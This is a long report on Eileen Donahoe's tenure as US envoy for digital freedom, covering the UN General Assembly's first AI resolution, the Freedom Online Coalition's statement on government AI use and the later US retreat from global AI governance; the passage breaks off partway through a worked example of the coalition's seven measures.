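# Eileen Donahoe as US Special Envoy and Coordinator for Digital Freedom, 2023–2024

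## The office, its powers and Donahoe's views

Eileen Donahoe is an American lawyer and diplomat who served as the first US Special Envoy and Coordinator for Digital Freedom, a State Department post, from 5 September 2023 to 13 December 2024. "Digital freedom" was the department's label for online freedoms, digital inclusion (wider access to technology) and information integrity (the accuracy and trustworthiness of information online). While Donahoe held the post, the United States led the first UN General Assembly resolution on artificial intelligence and signed the Council of Europe's treaty on AI. It also drafted a Freedom Online Coalition (FOC) statement on governments' own use of AI. The FOC is a group of governments that coordinates diplomacy on human rights online. Several offices worked on this AI diplomacy, and hers had limited powers.

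### The bureau and the envoy

Donahoe worked in the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy (CDP), which the State Department set up in April 2022 to lead US diplomacy on cyberspace and digital technology. The outgoing Trump administration had announced a bureau for cyberspace security and emerging technologies in January 2021, but President Biden's secretary of state, Antony Blinken, put forward a broader plan. A department spokesperson described its areas of focus as international cyberspace security, international digital policy and digital freedom, PubKGroup reported in *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*.

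Donahoe had argued for keeping digital freedom separate from security before she was offered the job. In *Top Technology Policy Priorities for the New Administration*, a paper she wrote at Stanford University in January 2021, she urged the incoming Biden team to treat the values at stake in technology policy as a strategic concern distinct from cybersecurity. She suggested an ambassador-at-large for digital affairs, a bureau that would cover human rights as well as security, and a US bid to chair the Freedom Online Coalition. By 2023 all of this had happened. Nathaniel Fick headed the Bureau of Cyberspace and Digital Policy as ambassador-at-large, and the United States chaired the coalition. Her paper may not have been the cause, since a bill in Congress, the Cyber Diplomacy Act, had already pushed the State Department in the same direction.

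Blinken announced her appointment on 11 September 2023. In a statement quoted in *U.S. President Biden Appoints Eileen Donahoe Special Envoy and Coordinator*, by the Nigerian press freedom group Media Rights Agenda, he said she would advance US priorities "around online freedoms, digital inclusion, and information integrity". Fick repeated the three phrases and called her the department's "chief advocate" for them, according to *Eileen Donahoe Appointed by White House as Inaugural Special Envoy and Coordinator*, the announcement from her home institute at Stanford, the Freeman Spogli Institute. Neither description of her role mentions AI, but in the same Stanford announcement Donahoe listed AI governance first among the things at stake, ahead of digital inclusion and the protection of human rights and democracy.

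A special envoy is a diplomat assigned to a subject rather than a country. Donahoe could negotiate under instructions, speak for the United States at meetings, and bring together companies, campaigners and officials. As coordinator, she was also responsible for persuading other parts of the government to work toward the same goals. She could not regulate a technology company, tell another department how to use AI, or commit the country to a treaty on her own authority.

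The Bureau of Democracy, Human Rights, and Labor (DRL), the department's human rights bureau, also worked on AI and human rights, and the US mission to the UN in New York conducted negotiations in the General Assembly. The work of CDP and DRL overlapped. Two weeks after Donahoe started, Fick and Uzra Zeya, the under secretary who oversaw DRL, hosted a meeting alongside the General Assembly for ministers from FOC countries and officials from developing countries, according to the U.S. State Department's *The United States Convenes Country Representatives and Other Stakeholders* (2023). A separate envoy covered critical and emerging technology, and that envoy's office had begun work in January 2023, according to the department's *Establishing the Office of the Special Envoy for Critical and Emerging Technology* (2023). A result in "US diplomacy on AI and human rights" could therefore belong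 to any of these offices, or to several at once, so Donahoe's title alone is weak evidence that she produced it.

The agreements they pursued also differ in legal force. A General Assembly resolution or a joint FOC statement is a political commitment that is not legally binding. A treaty legally binds only the states that ratify it, and only once it is in force; a signature signals the intention to join. Diplomats often settle for non-binding texts because they can finish them sooner and more states will accept them. The distinction is less sharp in human rights because a non-binding text on AI can refer to older treaties that already bind many of the states endorsing it, and Donahoe's approach to AI depends on that link.

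### From Geneva to Stanford

Donahoe began her career as a technology litigator in Silicon Valley. From 2010 to 2013 she was the first US ambassador to the UN Human Rights Council, a 47-member body based in Geneva. In July 2012 the Council adopted the first UN resolution on human rights on the internet, which affirmed that "the same rights that people have offline must also be protected online." Sweden led the drafting with a group of states that included the United States, and Donahoe campaigned for the text.

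She has used the same method ever since, getting states to affirm that a right they have already accepted covers a new technology. The resolution also shows that a state can join a consensus without changing its behavior. China, then a member of the Council, joined this one and went on censoring its internet.

After Geneva, Donahoe became director of global affairs at Human Rights Watch, where she worked on internet governance and digital security. She then co-founded and ran the Global Digital Policy Incubator at Stanford, a programme on how human rights law applies to digital technology, and took leave from it to become envoy. She had also sat on the FOC's advisory network of outside experts before joining the US government, which was then chairing the coalition.

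### Digital authoritarianism and a democratic alternative

Donahoe sees governments as choosing between rival models. In an essay for Just Security, which Democracy Digest quoted in *System Rivalry*, she described digital authoritarianism as a "governance model" that provides control and security for the state, whereas democracies should provide liberty and security for citizens. On this view, surveillance cameras, censorship software and propaganda should not be treated as separate problems.

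Her Stanford paper traced how the model spreads. Authoritarian governments sell surveillance and censorship tools abroad. China's investment in technology has given it influence in the bodies that set technical standards, such as the International Telecommunication Union, and its diplomats have won declarations of support in the Human Rights Council for its conduct in Xinjiang and Hong Kong. The doctrine of "cyber sovereignty", under which each state controls the internet within its own borders, underlies these efforts. Donahoe sees the doctrine as an old refusal to accept outside criticism on human rights, now extended to the digital realm.

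She thought denouncing China would not be enough because democracies had damaged their own case. Some had collected data without proper limits or passed content rules that restricted free expression, and the United States and Europe were quarrelling publicly over privacy and platforms. Her first priority was therefore to "get our own house in order" by checking whether the US government's own use of data and AI respected human rights. She then wanted to repair relations with Europe, rally democracies around a shared model, develop a strategy against the authoritarian one, and invest in internet access for people who had none. The paper also outlined three groups of countries. Ten would invest jointly in technology, twelve would settle disputes over regulation, and a larger group, built on the FOC, would defend rights-based government of digital society.

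In September 2024 Donahoe spoke at a UN event on digital public infrastructure, the shared systems for identity, payments and data exchange that a state can use to run its services. According to Digital Watch's transcript, *The Power of the Commons*, she acknowledged that the desire to be included in the digital economy drives governments to build these systems. But a digital identity scheme can also expose private data, discriminate, or shut people out of basic services. She said no developing country should have to trade its citizens' human rights for inclusion, and she backed a UN initiative on safeguards against such harms.

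She was enthusiastic as well as worried. She argued that technology could itself become a way of governing, because if engineers build privacy and equal treatment into a system, those values spread to every country that installs it. Presumably a system built on opposing values would spread those too, which is why she cared who supplied it. Kashifu Inuwa Abdullahi, the Nigerian official who spoke after her, emphasized different problems. He said that more than 40% of Nigerians were still excluded from digital life and that large technology companies had followed the laws and priorities of rich countries. He also wanted legal safeguards, but "inclusion with rights" appeals to a government in that position only if it actually brings more people online.

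### Why human rights law, and why for AI

Donahoe gave the fullest statement of her view on AI before she took the job, in *Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2019), written with her Stanford colleague Megan MacDuffee Metzger. The paper responded to the many sets of ethical principles that companies, professional bodies and universities were then publishing. Donahoe and Metzger welcomed these efforts but argued that no set of principles bound anyone who had not helped write it. They proposed judging AI by international human rights law instead, which is the core of what people now call rights-based AI governance.

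They used "human rights law" to mean the Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 and the treaties that turned it into legal obligations. They gave four reasons for using this law: it puts the effect on human beings at the centre of any assessment, covers procedure as well as substance, assigns duties to governments and responsibilities to companies, and already has worldwide recognition that no new code could match.

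Much of the article matches rights to problems. Bias in training data falls under the right to equal protection and non-discrimination. A court's reliance on an opaque score in sentencing bears on the rights to due process and an effective remedy. Algorithms that decide what people see online affect freedom of expression, autonomous weapons the right to life, and mass automation the right to work. For companies, Donahoe and Metzger relied on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011. Under these principles, a firm should assess how its products affect people's rights, consult those affected, publish its findings and help repair the harm. The principles do not themselves bind companies, so this part of the scheme depends on governments legislating or firms complying voluntarily.

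The two authors set aside artificial general intelligence, AI that would match or exceed human reasoning, as a technology that might never exist. Their framework covers decisions that a government or company makes with a machine's help, where there is always someone to hold responsible. It is less useful for systems that act in ways their makers neither intended nor understand.

### The objection from vagueness

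The legal scholar Nathalie Smuha has collected and rejected the standard complaints that human rights are too Western, too individualistic, too narrow and too abstract to guide AI. She also wants advocates to stop repeating the call for a rights-based approach and start on the steps that would make it work. The complaint about abstraction is the most damaging, because it casts doubt on the worldwide consensus on human rights law, which Donahoe values most. States may agree on that law only because its terms are loose enough for each to interpret in its own way.

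Facial recognition shows how hard human rights law can be to apply. Donahoe and Metzger cite a news report that police in Delhi used the technology to trace 3,000 missing children in four days, but they also warn that it lets a state watch everyone. Under human rights law, a measure that limits privacy must have a basis in law, serve a legitimate aim, and be necessary and proportionate to that aim. These are the right criteria, but they don't specify how many strangers' faces the police may scan to find one child, and two honest judges could disagree.

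Donahoe's Stanford paper contains some of the best evidence for the objection. It describes democratic allies losing trust in one another over what human rights require online. In July 2020 the EU's Court of Justice struck down Privacy Shield, the arrangement for sending personal data to the United States, as inconsistent with fundamental rights. The EU and the United States both profess a right to privacy, but they could not agree on how it should limit American surveillance. Countries also differ in which human rights treaties they have ratified. During Donahoe's tenure the United States had not ratified the covenant on economic and social rights, which includes the right to work, and China had not ratified the one on civil and political rights.

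Donahoe and Metzger concede that no state fully complies with the human rights framework, that governments interpret it in vastly different ways, and that applying it to AI "will take more work." But they argue that if governments negotiated a new global framework for AI today, it would probably be weaker than the existing one, given the influence of authoritarian states. They also argue that even governments that violate human rights tend to defend themselves in the language of human rights, which gives critics a standard to hold them to. Chatham House, the London policy institute, goes further and credits human rights with clarity and specificity, as well as legitimacy and working oversight mechanisms.

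The comparative answer is useful because it gives democracies a reason not to reopen the principles, and the 2012 internet resolution shows that the method can win votes. The answer does not, however, help an official decide whether to buy a particular system. For disputes between allies, Donahoe recommended a standing US–EU process to work through conflicting readings of the same rights, conceding that the law alone would not settle them.

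### Digital solidarity

In May 2024 the U.S. State Department published the *United States International Cyberspace & Digital Policy Strategy*, a plan for the next three to five years. Its central idea was "digital solidarity", by which the department meant that countries should pursue common aims together, come to one another's aid and help partners develop their own skills and defences. In practice this meant helping allies after cyberattacks, financing networks in poorer countries and bringing national rules on data closer together. The department contrasted this with "digital sovereignty", its term for governments blocking foreign firms or restricting the flow of data across borders.

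The Strategy clearly overlaps with Donahoe's views. In it, the department promised an "affirmative vision" grounded in international human rights law, accused China of trying to redefine "democracy" and "human rights" in UN negotiations, and accepted that American influence depended partly on consistency at home. But the department published the Strategy under Blinken's name as the work of the whole department, and the overlap does not show that Donahoe wrote any of it.

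The department expected AI to bring a revolution, possibly a faster one than the internet's. It hoped for gains in health, food security and disaster preparedness, and feared discrimination, stronger surveillance by authoritarian states, disinformation at scale, and military uses without adequate protection for civil liberties. Its response was to work with allies, protect open research, and bring emerging economies into the development and use of AI. The chapter on AI sets no deadline or target for judging success.

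Solidarity also had a commercial side. The department wanted to safeguard innovation from "regulatory excesses", complained about foreign rules that singled out American companies, and worried about allies shutting out American cloud providers. A European official could fairly read parts of the Strategy as a case for market access. The human rights commitments could still be sincere, but partners had reason to ask whether human rights or commercial interests would take priority when they conflicted.

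### The censorship charge

Information integrity was the most disputed part of Donahoe's mandate at home. The U.S. State Department presented online manipulation, especially by Russia and China, as a fundamental threat to democracy, and gave technology platforms a role in reducing it. Many conservatives believed that officials who fight disinformation end up deciding which lawful opinions Americans may read. They pointed to officials who had pressed social media companies over posts about Covid-19 and elections. Missouri and Louisiana sued, but the Supreme Court held in *Murthy v. Missouri* in June 2024 that the plaintiffs lacked standing, so it did not rule on whether the officials had coerced the companies or only persuaded them.

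The chief target inside the State Department was the Global Engagement Center, an office for countering foreign propaganda that was separate from CDP. In December 2023, Texas and two conservative outlets, *The Daily Wire* and *The Federalist*, sued the department, alleging that the center had supported tools that steered advertisers and readers away from the outlets. The center's defenders replied that it worked against covert operations by foreign governments, and that exposing propaganda is different from suppressing it.

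Donahoe's proposals partly support this reply. She opposed rules that make platforms liable for what users post, because such rules endanger free expression, and preferred transparency about algorithms, more control for users, and teaching the public to judge sources. None of this requires anyone to delete a post. Yet she also proposed a forum in which governments, companies and researchers would share information about disinformation, and in 2020 she urged platforms to use their own right to free expression against political falsehoods. Her critics fear this sort of informal contact, since an official can pressure a company in private without creating a rule that anyone could challenge. Their charge is much stronger against such contact than against media literacy classes, and its strength depends on whether the company feels free to refuse.

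### After December 2024

Donahoe left on 13 December 2024, five weeks before Donald Trump returned to the presidency. The Global Engagement Center closed the same month, after Congress declined to extend its mandate. On his first day Trump signed an order against "federal censorship", accusing the previous administration of using disinformation as a pretext to restrict speech. In April 2025 his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, shut the small office that had inherited the center's work and announced a reorganisation of the department. Rubio abolished the under secretary's post that Zeya had held, cut back DRL and placed it under the official in charge of foreign assistance, and moved CDP into the department's economic wing. In July the department dismissed more than 1,300 staff. Nobody appears to have succeeded Donahoe. Because the White House had created her post, a later administration could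 leave it empty without an act of Congress.

She has since returned to Stanford as an affiliated scholar. Her university biography, Stanford CISAC's *Eileen Donahoe*, lists technical methods for aligning AI with democratic norms among the incubator's research priorities. According to the World Economic Forum's *Eileen Donahoe*, her work and investments now centre on AI alignment research, AI assurance (tools for checking that a system behaves as its makers claim) and new forms of governance. She is also managing partner of an investment firm, Sympatico Ventures, according to her contributor page at Tech Policy Press, so she has a financial as well as a scholarly interest in the field. These profiles don't describe any results of her work on these subjects.

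In 2019, Donahoe and Metzger called for computer scientists and human rights lawyers to work out together how the law applies to machines, and other researchers have begun to try this. *Can AI Agents Be Aligned With Human Rights*, published in Tech Policy Press, proposes converting human rights law into training signals, so that a model learns to respect rights before its release instead of relying on guardrails added afterwards. *Toward Human Rights Benchmarking for LLMs* (2026) presents a test in which a model reads a realistic situation, identifies violations and connects them to the relevant sources of law. The test is based on treaties and the UN committees' interpretations of them because these have legal force regardless of what any particular population prefers.

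That choice revives the old objection in a technical form. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) asks how anyone can align a system with law that is ambiguous, inconsistent and contested, and notes that law is silent on many moral questions. It also raises the concern of an AI system that never contests an entrenched interpretation. Human rights lawyers have spent decades contesting such interpretations, including in the successful campaign to apply rights written before the internet to life online.

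## Winning agreement on AI at the UN General Assembly

On 21 March 2024 the UN General Assembly adopted its first resolution on artificial intelligence, which the United States had proposed. *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (A/RES/78/265) passed without a vote. Most of the text concerns economic development, but one paragraph applies existing human rights law to AI, as Donahoe had urged since 2019.

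### The negotiation

In October 2023, President Biden issued an executive order on AI that directed the US government to lead efforts toward an international framework for AI. The phrase "safe, secure and trustworthy" in the resolution's title comes from that order, according to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution on Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy* (2024), a legal note published for the American Society of International Law.

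The talks took "nearly four months" according to the White House, and about three according to other official accounts. American diplomats consulted more than 120 countries and held over 40 hours of sessions, according to Data Center Knowledge's *United Nations Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution To Safely Develop AI* (2024). A senior US official, speaking anonymously, told reporters of "lots of heated conversations" with adversaries, including Russia and China. The final draft is dated 11 March, which some databases mistakenly list as the date of adoption.

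Reports conflict on whether Russia supported the resolution. Data Center Knowledge wrote that it had Russian and Chinese support and passed "unanimously". Lederer (2024), in *The UN adopts a resolution backing efforts to ensure artificial intelligence is* for the Associated Press, took adoption by consensus to mean that all 193 member states supported it. The evidence for Russia's support is thinner. China was one of 123 co-sponsors, as Besheer (2024) reported in *At UN, Nations Cooperate Toward Safe, Trustworthy AI Systems* for Voice of America, but neither journalist named Russia among them. Russia did take part in the talks, and the anonymous official said that the Americans had accepted most of the edits that Russia, China and Cuba suggested. Russia then let the text pass without asking for a vote, which a government may do because it likes a text or because it thinks the text harmless.

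The draft of 11 March shows only the outcome of the talks, not which lines those three governments changed or what the United States gave up to keep their support.

### Why the Assembly, and why development

Smaller groups had reached most of the earlier agreements on AI. The Bletchley Declaration of November 2023, on the risks of advanced AI, had the backing of 28 states and the European Union. According to Data Center Knowledge, the Biden administration turned to the UN after critics complained that such agreements left out developing countries. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the aim was "a truly global conversation".

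The United States was also competing with other governments to shape AI governance. China had launched its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and the European Union was completing its AI Act, while Congress was not close to passing a comparable law. A UN resolution allowed the administration to lead internationally on AI even though it could not get legislation through Congress.

Developing countries hold most of the Assembly's seats, which helps explain why the text presents AI chiefly as a means of reaching the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's 17 targets for 2030 on matters such as hunger, health and schooling. Progress toward them was badly behind schedule. With this framing, governments that had little interest in an American text on human rights had a reason to sponsor one on farming, medicine and flood prediction. The framing required little of the United States,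 because the resolution commits no money. The text mentions transferring technology to poorer countries only "on mutually agreed terms", so no company has to share its technology against its will.

The resolution left military AI to other negotiations. The United States was already gathering support for a declaration it had drafted on the responsible military use of AI, which 54 countries had endorsed by October 2024. Linda Thomas-Greenfield, the US ambassador to the UN, hoped that the talks on civilian AI would be a model for later ones on peace and security, as Mishra reported in *General Assembly adopts landmark resolution on artificial intelligence*. A vote later in 2024 suggests that excluding military AI also protected the consensus on the resolution. When the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted on a mild draft on military AI, 165 states supported it, Russia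 and North Korea opposed it, and six states abstained, according to the United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain*.

### What the resolution asks of governments

The UN General Assembly's *UNGA Resolution A/78/L.49* (2024) has thirteen operative paragraphs, which set out what its sponsors want done. In the first two, the Assembly resolves to narrow the gap in access to AI and to promote safe, secure and trustworthy systems. In the fourth, it asks states to help developing countries with training, internet connections, computing resources and finance.

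The sixth is the longest, with seventeen measures for governments to promote. They include:

- testing systems for risks before deployment, and letting users and outside researchers report faults afterwards;
- labelling or watermarking AI-generated content where this is technically feasible;
- finding and reducing bias in training data;
- giving people notice and an explanation of automated decisions, with human review or another remedy;
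- studying the effects of AI on jobs.

Many regulators would recognise this list, but the paragraph only "encourages" states to act on it, "where appropriate" and in line with their national priorities, so a government that did nothing could still say it had followed the resolution. Other paragraphs favour the free movement of data across borders, where feasible, and encourage companies to follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which Donahoe and Metzger had also relied on.

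### The call to stop using some systems

Paragraph 5 contains the resolution's strongest language. It states that human rights "must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle" of AI systems, and it applies the 2012 formula that people have the same rights online as offline to that life cycle. It also calls on states to "refrain from or cease the use" of any system that is "impossible to operate in compliance with international human rights law" or that poses "undue risks to the enjoyment of human rights", especially for people in vulnerable situations.

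The resolution addresses its call to all member states and, "where applicable", to other stakeholders. These would include companies, but the Assembly did not say when the call applies to them. The call also covers only the use of AI systems, although the resolution defines their life cycle as running from before design through sale and procurement to retirement. A firm that builds and exports a surveillance system could therefore argue that the call to stop does not apply to it.

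The word "impossible" in the resolution sets a high bar. Facial recognition software used to trace missing children, as in Delhi, can also track everyone at a protest. Because the software has a lawful use, a government could argue that it can be operated lawfully, however the government uses it. Only a system with an unlawful purpose, such as one built to pick out members of an ethnic minority for arrest, would clearly be impossible to operate lawfully. A state using such a system would usually be breaking human rights law already, so on this point the resolution adds political pressure but little new obligation.

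The "undue risks" wording could have more effect, since it calls on governments to stop before anyone's rights have been violated. It also implies that some risk to human rights is acceptable, but the paragraph doesn't specify how much or who decides, and it omits the usual test of necessity and proportionality. Each government judges its own systems, and the resolution provides no court, inspector or penalty for one that judges badly.

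A stronger version of the idea had already circulated at the UN. In September 2021 Michelle Bachelet, then the UN High Commissioner for Human Rights, called for a ban on AI applications that could not comply with human rights law, and for a moratorium on the sale and use of those that posed a serious risk. The Assembly's version is a request rather than a ban, and it does not cover sales. However, it passed without objection from governments that buy and sell such systems, whereas Bachelet's proposal was one official's recommendation.

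### Who can claim the credit

Thomas-Greenfield was the resolution's main public advocate. She introduced it in the Assembly and then defended it to the press alongside ambassadors from the Bahamas, Japan, Morocco, the Netherlands, Singapore and the United Kingdom. Sullivan and Vice President Kamala Harris issued statements. Neither the White House statement nor the UN's summary of the meeting, *General Assembly Adopts Landmark Resolution on Steering Artificial Intelligence towards Global Good*, mentions Donahoe.

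Donahoe had been envoy for six months by then, and the resolution touches on much of her brief. Its preamble, for example, lists information integrity among the things that badly designed or misused AI can undermine. She may well have advised on the resolution. But paragraph 5's resemblance to her writings is weak evidence that she wrote it, since Bachelet and others at the UN had been making the same argument for years. The documented credit belongs to Thomas-Greenfield and the US mission in New York, with support from the White House.

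### Praise and demands from civil society

Shortly after the adoption, Access Now, Privacy International and other campaign groups issued a joint response, which ARTICLE 19 published as *UN: AI resolution must prioritise human rights and sustainable development*. They strongly commended the call to stop using some systems, particularly because it applied to more than just states. They said getting such a message accepted had been "an uphill battle". They wanted governments to go on to ban specific technologies, including software that claims to recognise people's emotions or detect their gender.

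Their sharpest criticism concerned military AI. They argued that blanket exemptions for the armed forces are inconsistent with international law, that military systems need safeguards at least as much as civilian ones, and that nobody had defined the boundary between the two. The last point is hard to answer, because an army and a police force can buy the same image-recognition software, and the resolution does not specify whether it covers systems with both uses.

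The groups also complained that the text offered "stronger partnerships" when poor countries needed funding, and that it treated AI as a remedy for problems such as climate change, where the real obstacle was political will. They also objected that the United States had taken the resolution directly to the plenary, the meeting of the full membership, when the Assembly usually develops resolutions in its committees. They asked for a companion resolution from the UN's human rights bodies to address issues that the text, which was about development, had covered only briefly.

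### Does a non-binding text matter?

The resolution arguably does not constrain the governments that supported it. According to the American Society of International Law's note, it creates no rules, starts no work on a binding instrument and proposes no form of international AI governance. Governments that wanted legal obligations had to look elsewhere, for example to the Council of Europe's AI treaty. China co-sponsored the resolution without being obliged to change its 2023 rules on generative AI, which forbid content that incites the overthrow of the socialist system or damages the national image.

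Defenders of such texts reply that they work slowly, by getting states to agree on wording. Once states have accepted a sentence, negotiators can copy it into the next document, and a government that wants to delete it has to explain why. ARTICLE 19 and its partners planned to use paragraph 5 this way in the coming talks on the Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital policy. *AI governance*, an article by CIVICUS Lens, makes a similar argument about a later AI resolution, suggesting that its non-binding process might eventually produce binding norms. The argument is plausible but hard to refute, because its supporters can always say that the effect has yet to arrive. A government withdrawing a surveillance system and citing paragraph 5 would be much better evidence than another UN document repeating a sentence.

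### From the Compact to Geneva

In July 2024 the Assembly adopted another resolution on AI without a vote. The resolution, led by China and supported by the United States, was about helping developing countries build up their AI skills and resources. In September, member states adopted the Global Digital Compact at the Summit of the Future in New York. The Compact, for which the Freedom Online Coalition had made proposals, committed them to creating a scientific panel on AI and a regular global dialogue on AI governance.

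Resolution 78/265 was only partly responsible for these bodies. It referred to the forthcoming Compact and called for further discussion, but did not propose either body. An advisory group set up in 2023 by the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, recommended them, according to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals About Global Power*, an analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS.

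Spain and Costa Rica led the talks on how the bodies would work, and the Assembly settled the terms on 26 August 2025 in resolution 79/325. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve in a personal capacity and publish a yearly assessment of research on AI's opportunities, risks and effects. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance is an annual meeting of governments, companies, researchers and campaigners. Neither body can make rules. Iraq, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a large bloc of developing countries, said they had shown "considerable flexibility" but still expected real help with building capacity, according to the United Nations' summary of the 26 August meeting, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

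The first full Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with delegations from 163 countries and over 60 ministers, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The panel presented its first report, completed in three months. Zach Lampell, a lawyer at the International Center for Not-for-Profit Law, was struck by how far leaders agreed on human-centred AI under the rule of law. But he added, in ICNL's *Five Questions on the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), that the systems in wide use did not match that vision, citing the panel's evidence of mass surveillance and AI-made images of child sexual abuse. Governments had been agreeing on similar principles since at least March 2024.

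According to Xinhua's *UN General Assembly concludes general debate* (2026), 128 delegations raised AI in the Assembly's general debate in September 2026, up from five in 2022.

### The American reversal

The Trump administration let resolution 79/325 pass by consensus in August 2025 but rejected its purpose within a month, which shows that adoption without a vote does not always mean agreement. At the Security Council on 24 September, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, said that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI" (Axios, 2025). The United States stayed away from the launch of the Global Dialogue the next day.

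When the Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026, the United States this time demanded a recorded vote. Its delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. The Assembly approved the members by 117 votes to 2, with only Paraguay joining the United States in voting against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, Ukraine because it objected to the Russian nominee, though it supported the panel. America's European and Asian allies voted in favour, as did Russia and China.

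The administration defends its position by arguing that international bodies tend to produce burdensome rules, that China has growing influence over them, and that governments should regulate AI according to their own people's needs. At a summit in India the same month, Kratsios said that AI governance "must be local" (*Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, 2026). In June 2026, Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, was still "highly skeptical of supranational bodies" but open to working with allies on certain security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

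Concern about Chinese influence can also be an argument for taking part. Resolution 78/265 had shown that the United States could write the first draft and have China co-sponsor the result. By staying out, the United States leaves the drafting to others, as happened in November 2026, when Russia introduced a resolution on AI governance in the Second Committee, which handles economic matters. Belarus, Burkina Faso, Nicaragua and North Korea co-sponsored it, and the committee approved it by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026), which draws on a UN press release, gives 47 abstentions, while *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, gives 42. The United States complained that the draft favoured particular technologies. The European Union said the draft tried to influence a separate UN process before that process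 had properly begun, and Canada described its objections as mainly procedural.

Like the American resolution, the Russian draft leaves out military AI. According to Kommersant, it also provides that human rights must be respected, protected and promoted throughout the life cycle of AI systems, which repeats the opening of paragraph 5 of the American resolution almost word for word. That the sentence outlasted American support for the effort could be cited as evidence of the value of agreed language, but the draft was also endorsed by North Korea, which lets very few of its people use the internet. The draft was due to go before the full Assembly in December 2026.

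## Agreeing rules for governments' own use of AI in the Freedom Online Coalition

Resolution 78/265 left each government to judge whether its own AI systems respected human rights. Six months later, the Freedom Online Coalition published more detailed guidance on how to judge this, in a joint statement that the United States had drafted. The statement covers AI that governments build, buy and use themselves, the area where Donahoe had wanted democracies to fix their own practices first.

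### How the coalition agrees a text

Roughly 15 governments founded the FOC in The Hague in December 2011. It had 32 members by 2020 and 42 by the end of 2024. One member chairs it for a year at a time, with help from a steering committee of up to a third of the membership. An advisory network, made up of people from campaign groups, companies and universities, comments on drafts but cannot block them. Global Partners Digital, a British organisation, runs the secretariat.

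Under the Freedom Online Coalition's *Terms of Reference* (2023), the chair assigns one member to draft each joint statement. The other governments comment, and the final version then goes through a "silence procedure", in which it passes unless a member objects in writing, usually within fifteen days. If a member objects, the drafter can still publish the statement in the names of the governments that choose to sign it. The drafting government has a good deal of influence because the others react to its wording.

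### The United States as chair and drafter

The United States chaired the coalition in 2023. Wendy Sherman, then deputy secretary of state, set out its goals that March (DFRLab, *Wendy Sherman on the United States’ priorities as it takes the helm*). She wanted to protect activists online, resist digital authoritarianism and widen access to the internet. On AI, she wanted members to agree on policies against automated censorship and the suppression of free expression. The same month, the coalition published voluntary principles on governments' use of surveillance technology, and in August it adopted new rules of procedure. Donahoe became envoy in September, when most of the American chairship was over.

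The Netherlands took the chair in 2024. The United States stayed on the steering committee and drafted two of the year's five joint statements, one on the UN cybercrime treaty and one on AI, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *End of Year Report 2024*.

The AI statement began as a narrower "pledge" on AI procurement, which American diplomats were preparing in June 2024, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #5 2024* (2025). By the end of July the draft also covered the design, development, deployment and use of AI. By late August its title had changed from "pledge" to "joint statement", and members had until 2 September to send line edits, according to the Freedom Online Coalition's *FOC Steering Committee Monthly Meeting #8 2024* (2025). The minutes do not include a reason for the new title. It sounds less like a promise, although the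 final text still uses the word "pledge" twice.

Germany was drafting a separate statement on AI governance at the time. The United States urged caution because a public statement might overtake private talks between governments on the Global Digital Compact, and Germany agreed to wait. The German text is not among the five statements the coalition issued that year.

Blinken announced the American text on 23 September 2024, at a ministerial meeting that the Netherlands hosted alongside the UN General Assembly. He presented it together with resolution 78/265 and the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and said that "all of us should move swiftly to implement these principles" (Blinken, 2024, *Secretary Antony J. Blinken at the Freedom Online Coalition Ministerial Event*). Neither his speech nor the coalition's report mentions Donahoe. The report credits the drafting to "the United States" and does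 not specify whether her bureau (CDP) or the human rights bureau (DRL) wrote it. DRL was active on the subject, and ran an FOC session on AI and marginalised groups that December.

### What counts as high-risk, and what is left out

The Freedom Online Coalition's first statement on AI, the *FOC Joint Statement on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2020), concentrated on the use of AI for repression, especially through facial recognition and automated censorship. It also asked governments to assess the human rights impact of AI in public services, but gave little detail on how to do so. The coalition's *Joint Statement on Responsible Government Practices for AI Technologies* (2024) supplies much of that detail in seven measures.

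A footnote defines high-risk AI as systems "that impact human rights and/or safety", and adds that these may be more common in health care, law enforcement, justice and public benefits. The definition is broad and sets no threshold for impact, so it is unclear whether it covers a chatbot that gives out office opening hours, which could affect someone's access to a benefit. The measure on monitoring refers to "high-impact contexts", which the text doesn't define.

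The statement does not apply to AI that governments use for national security, which its signatories say is "best addressed through separate processes". The 2020 statement had no such exclusion. The United States had a separate process under way, and in October 2024 Biden issued a memorandum on AI in national security with its own list of prohibited uses. Other members may have had nothing comparable. Each government also decides what counts as national security, so a government that buys software to watch protesters could try to exempt it by calling it national security.

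### The seven measures in a benefits office

To see what the measures would require, suppose a ministry buys software that gives each housing benefit claim a fraud score, and officials freeze payment on high-scoring claims until someone has investigated. The footnote lists public benefits as one of its sectors, so the ministry could hardly deny that the system is high-risk.

**Respect international obligations.** The ministry must use the software in line with international law, including human rights law, which here covers at least the claimants' rights to privacy, social security and equal treatment. This measure is unqualified, but it mostly restates duties the state already has. A published legal analysis would be some evidence of compliance.

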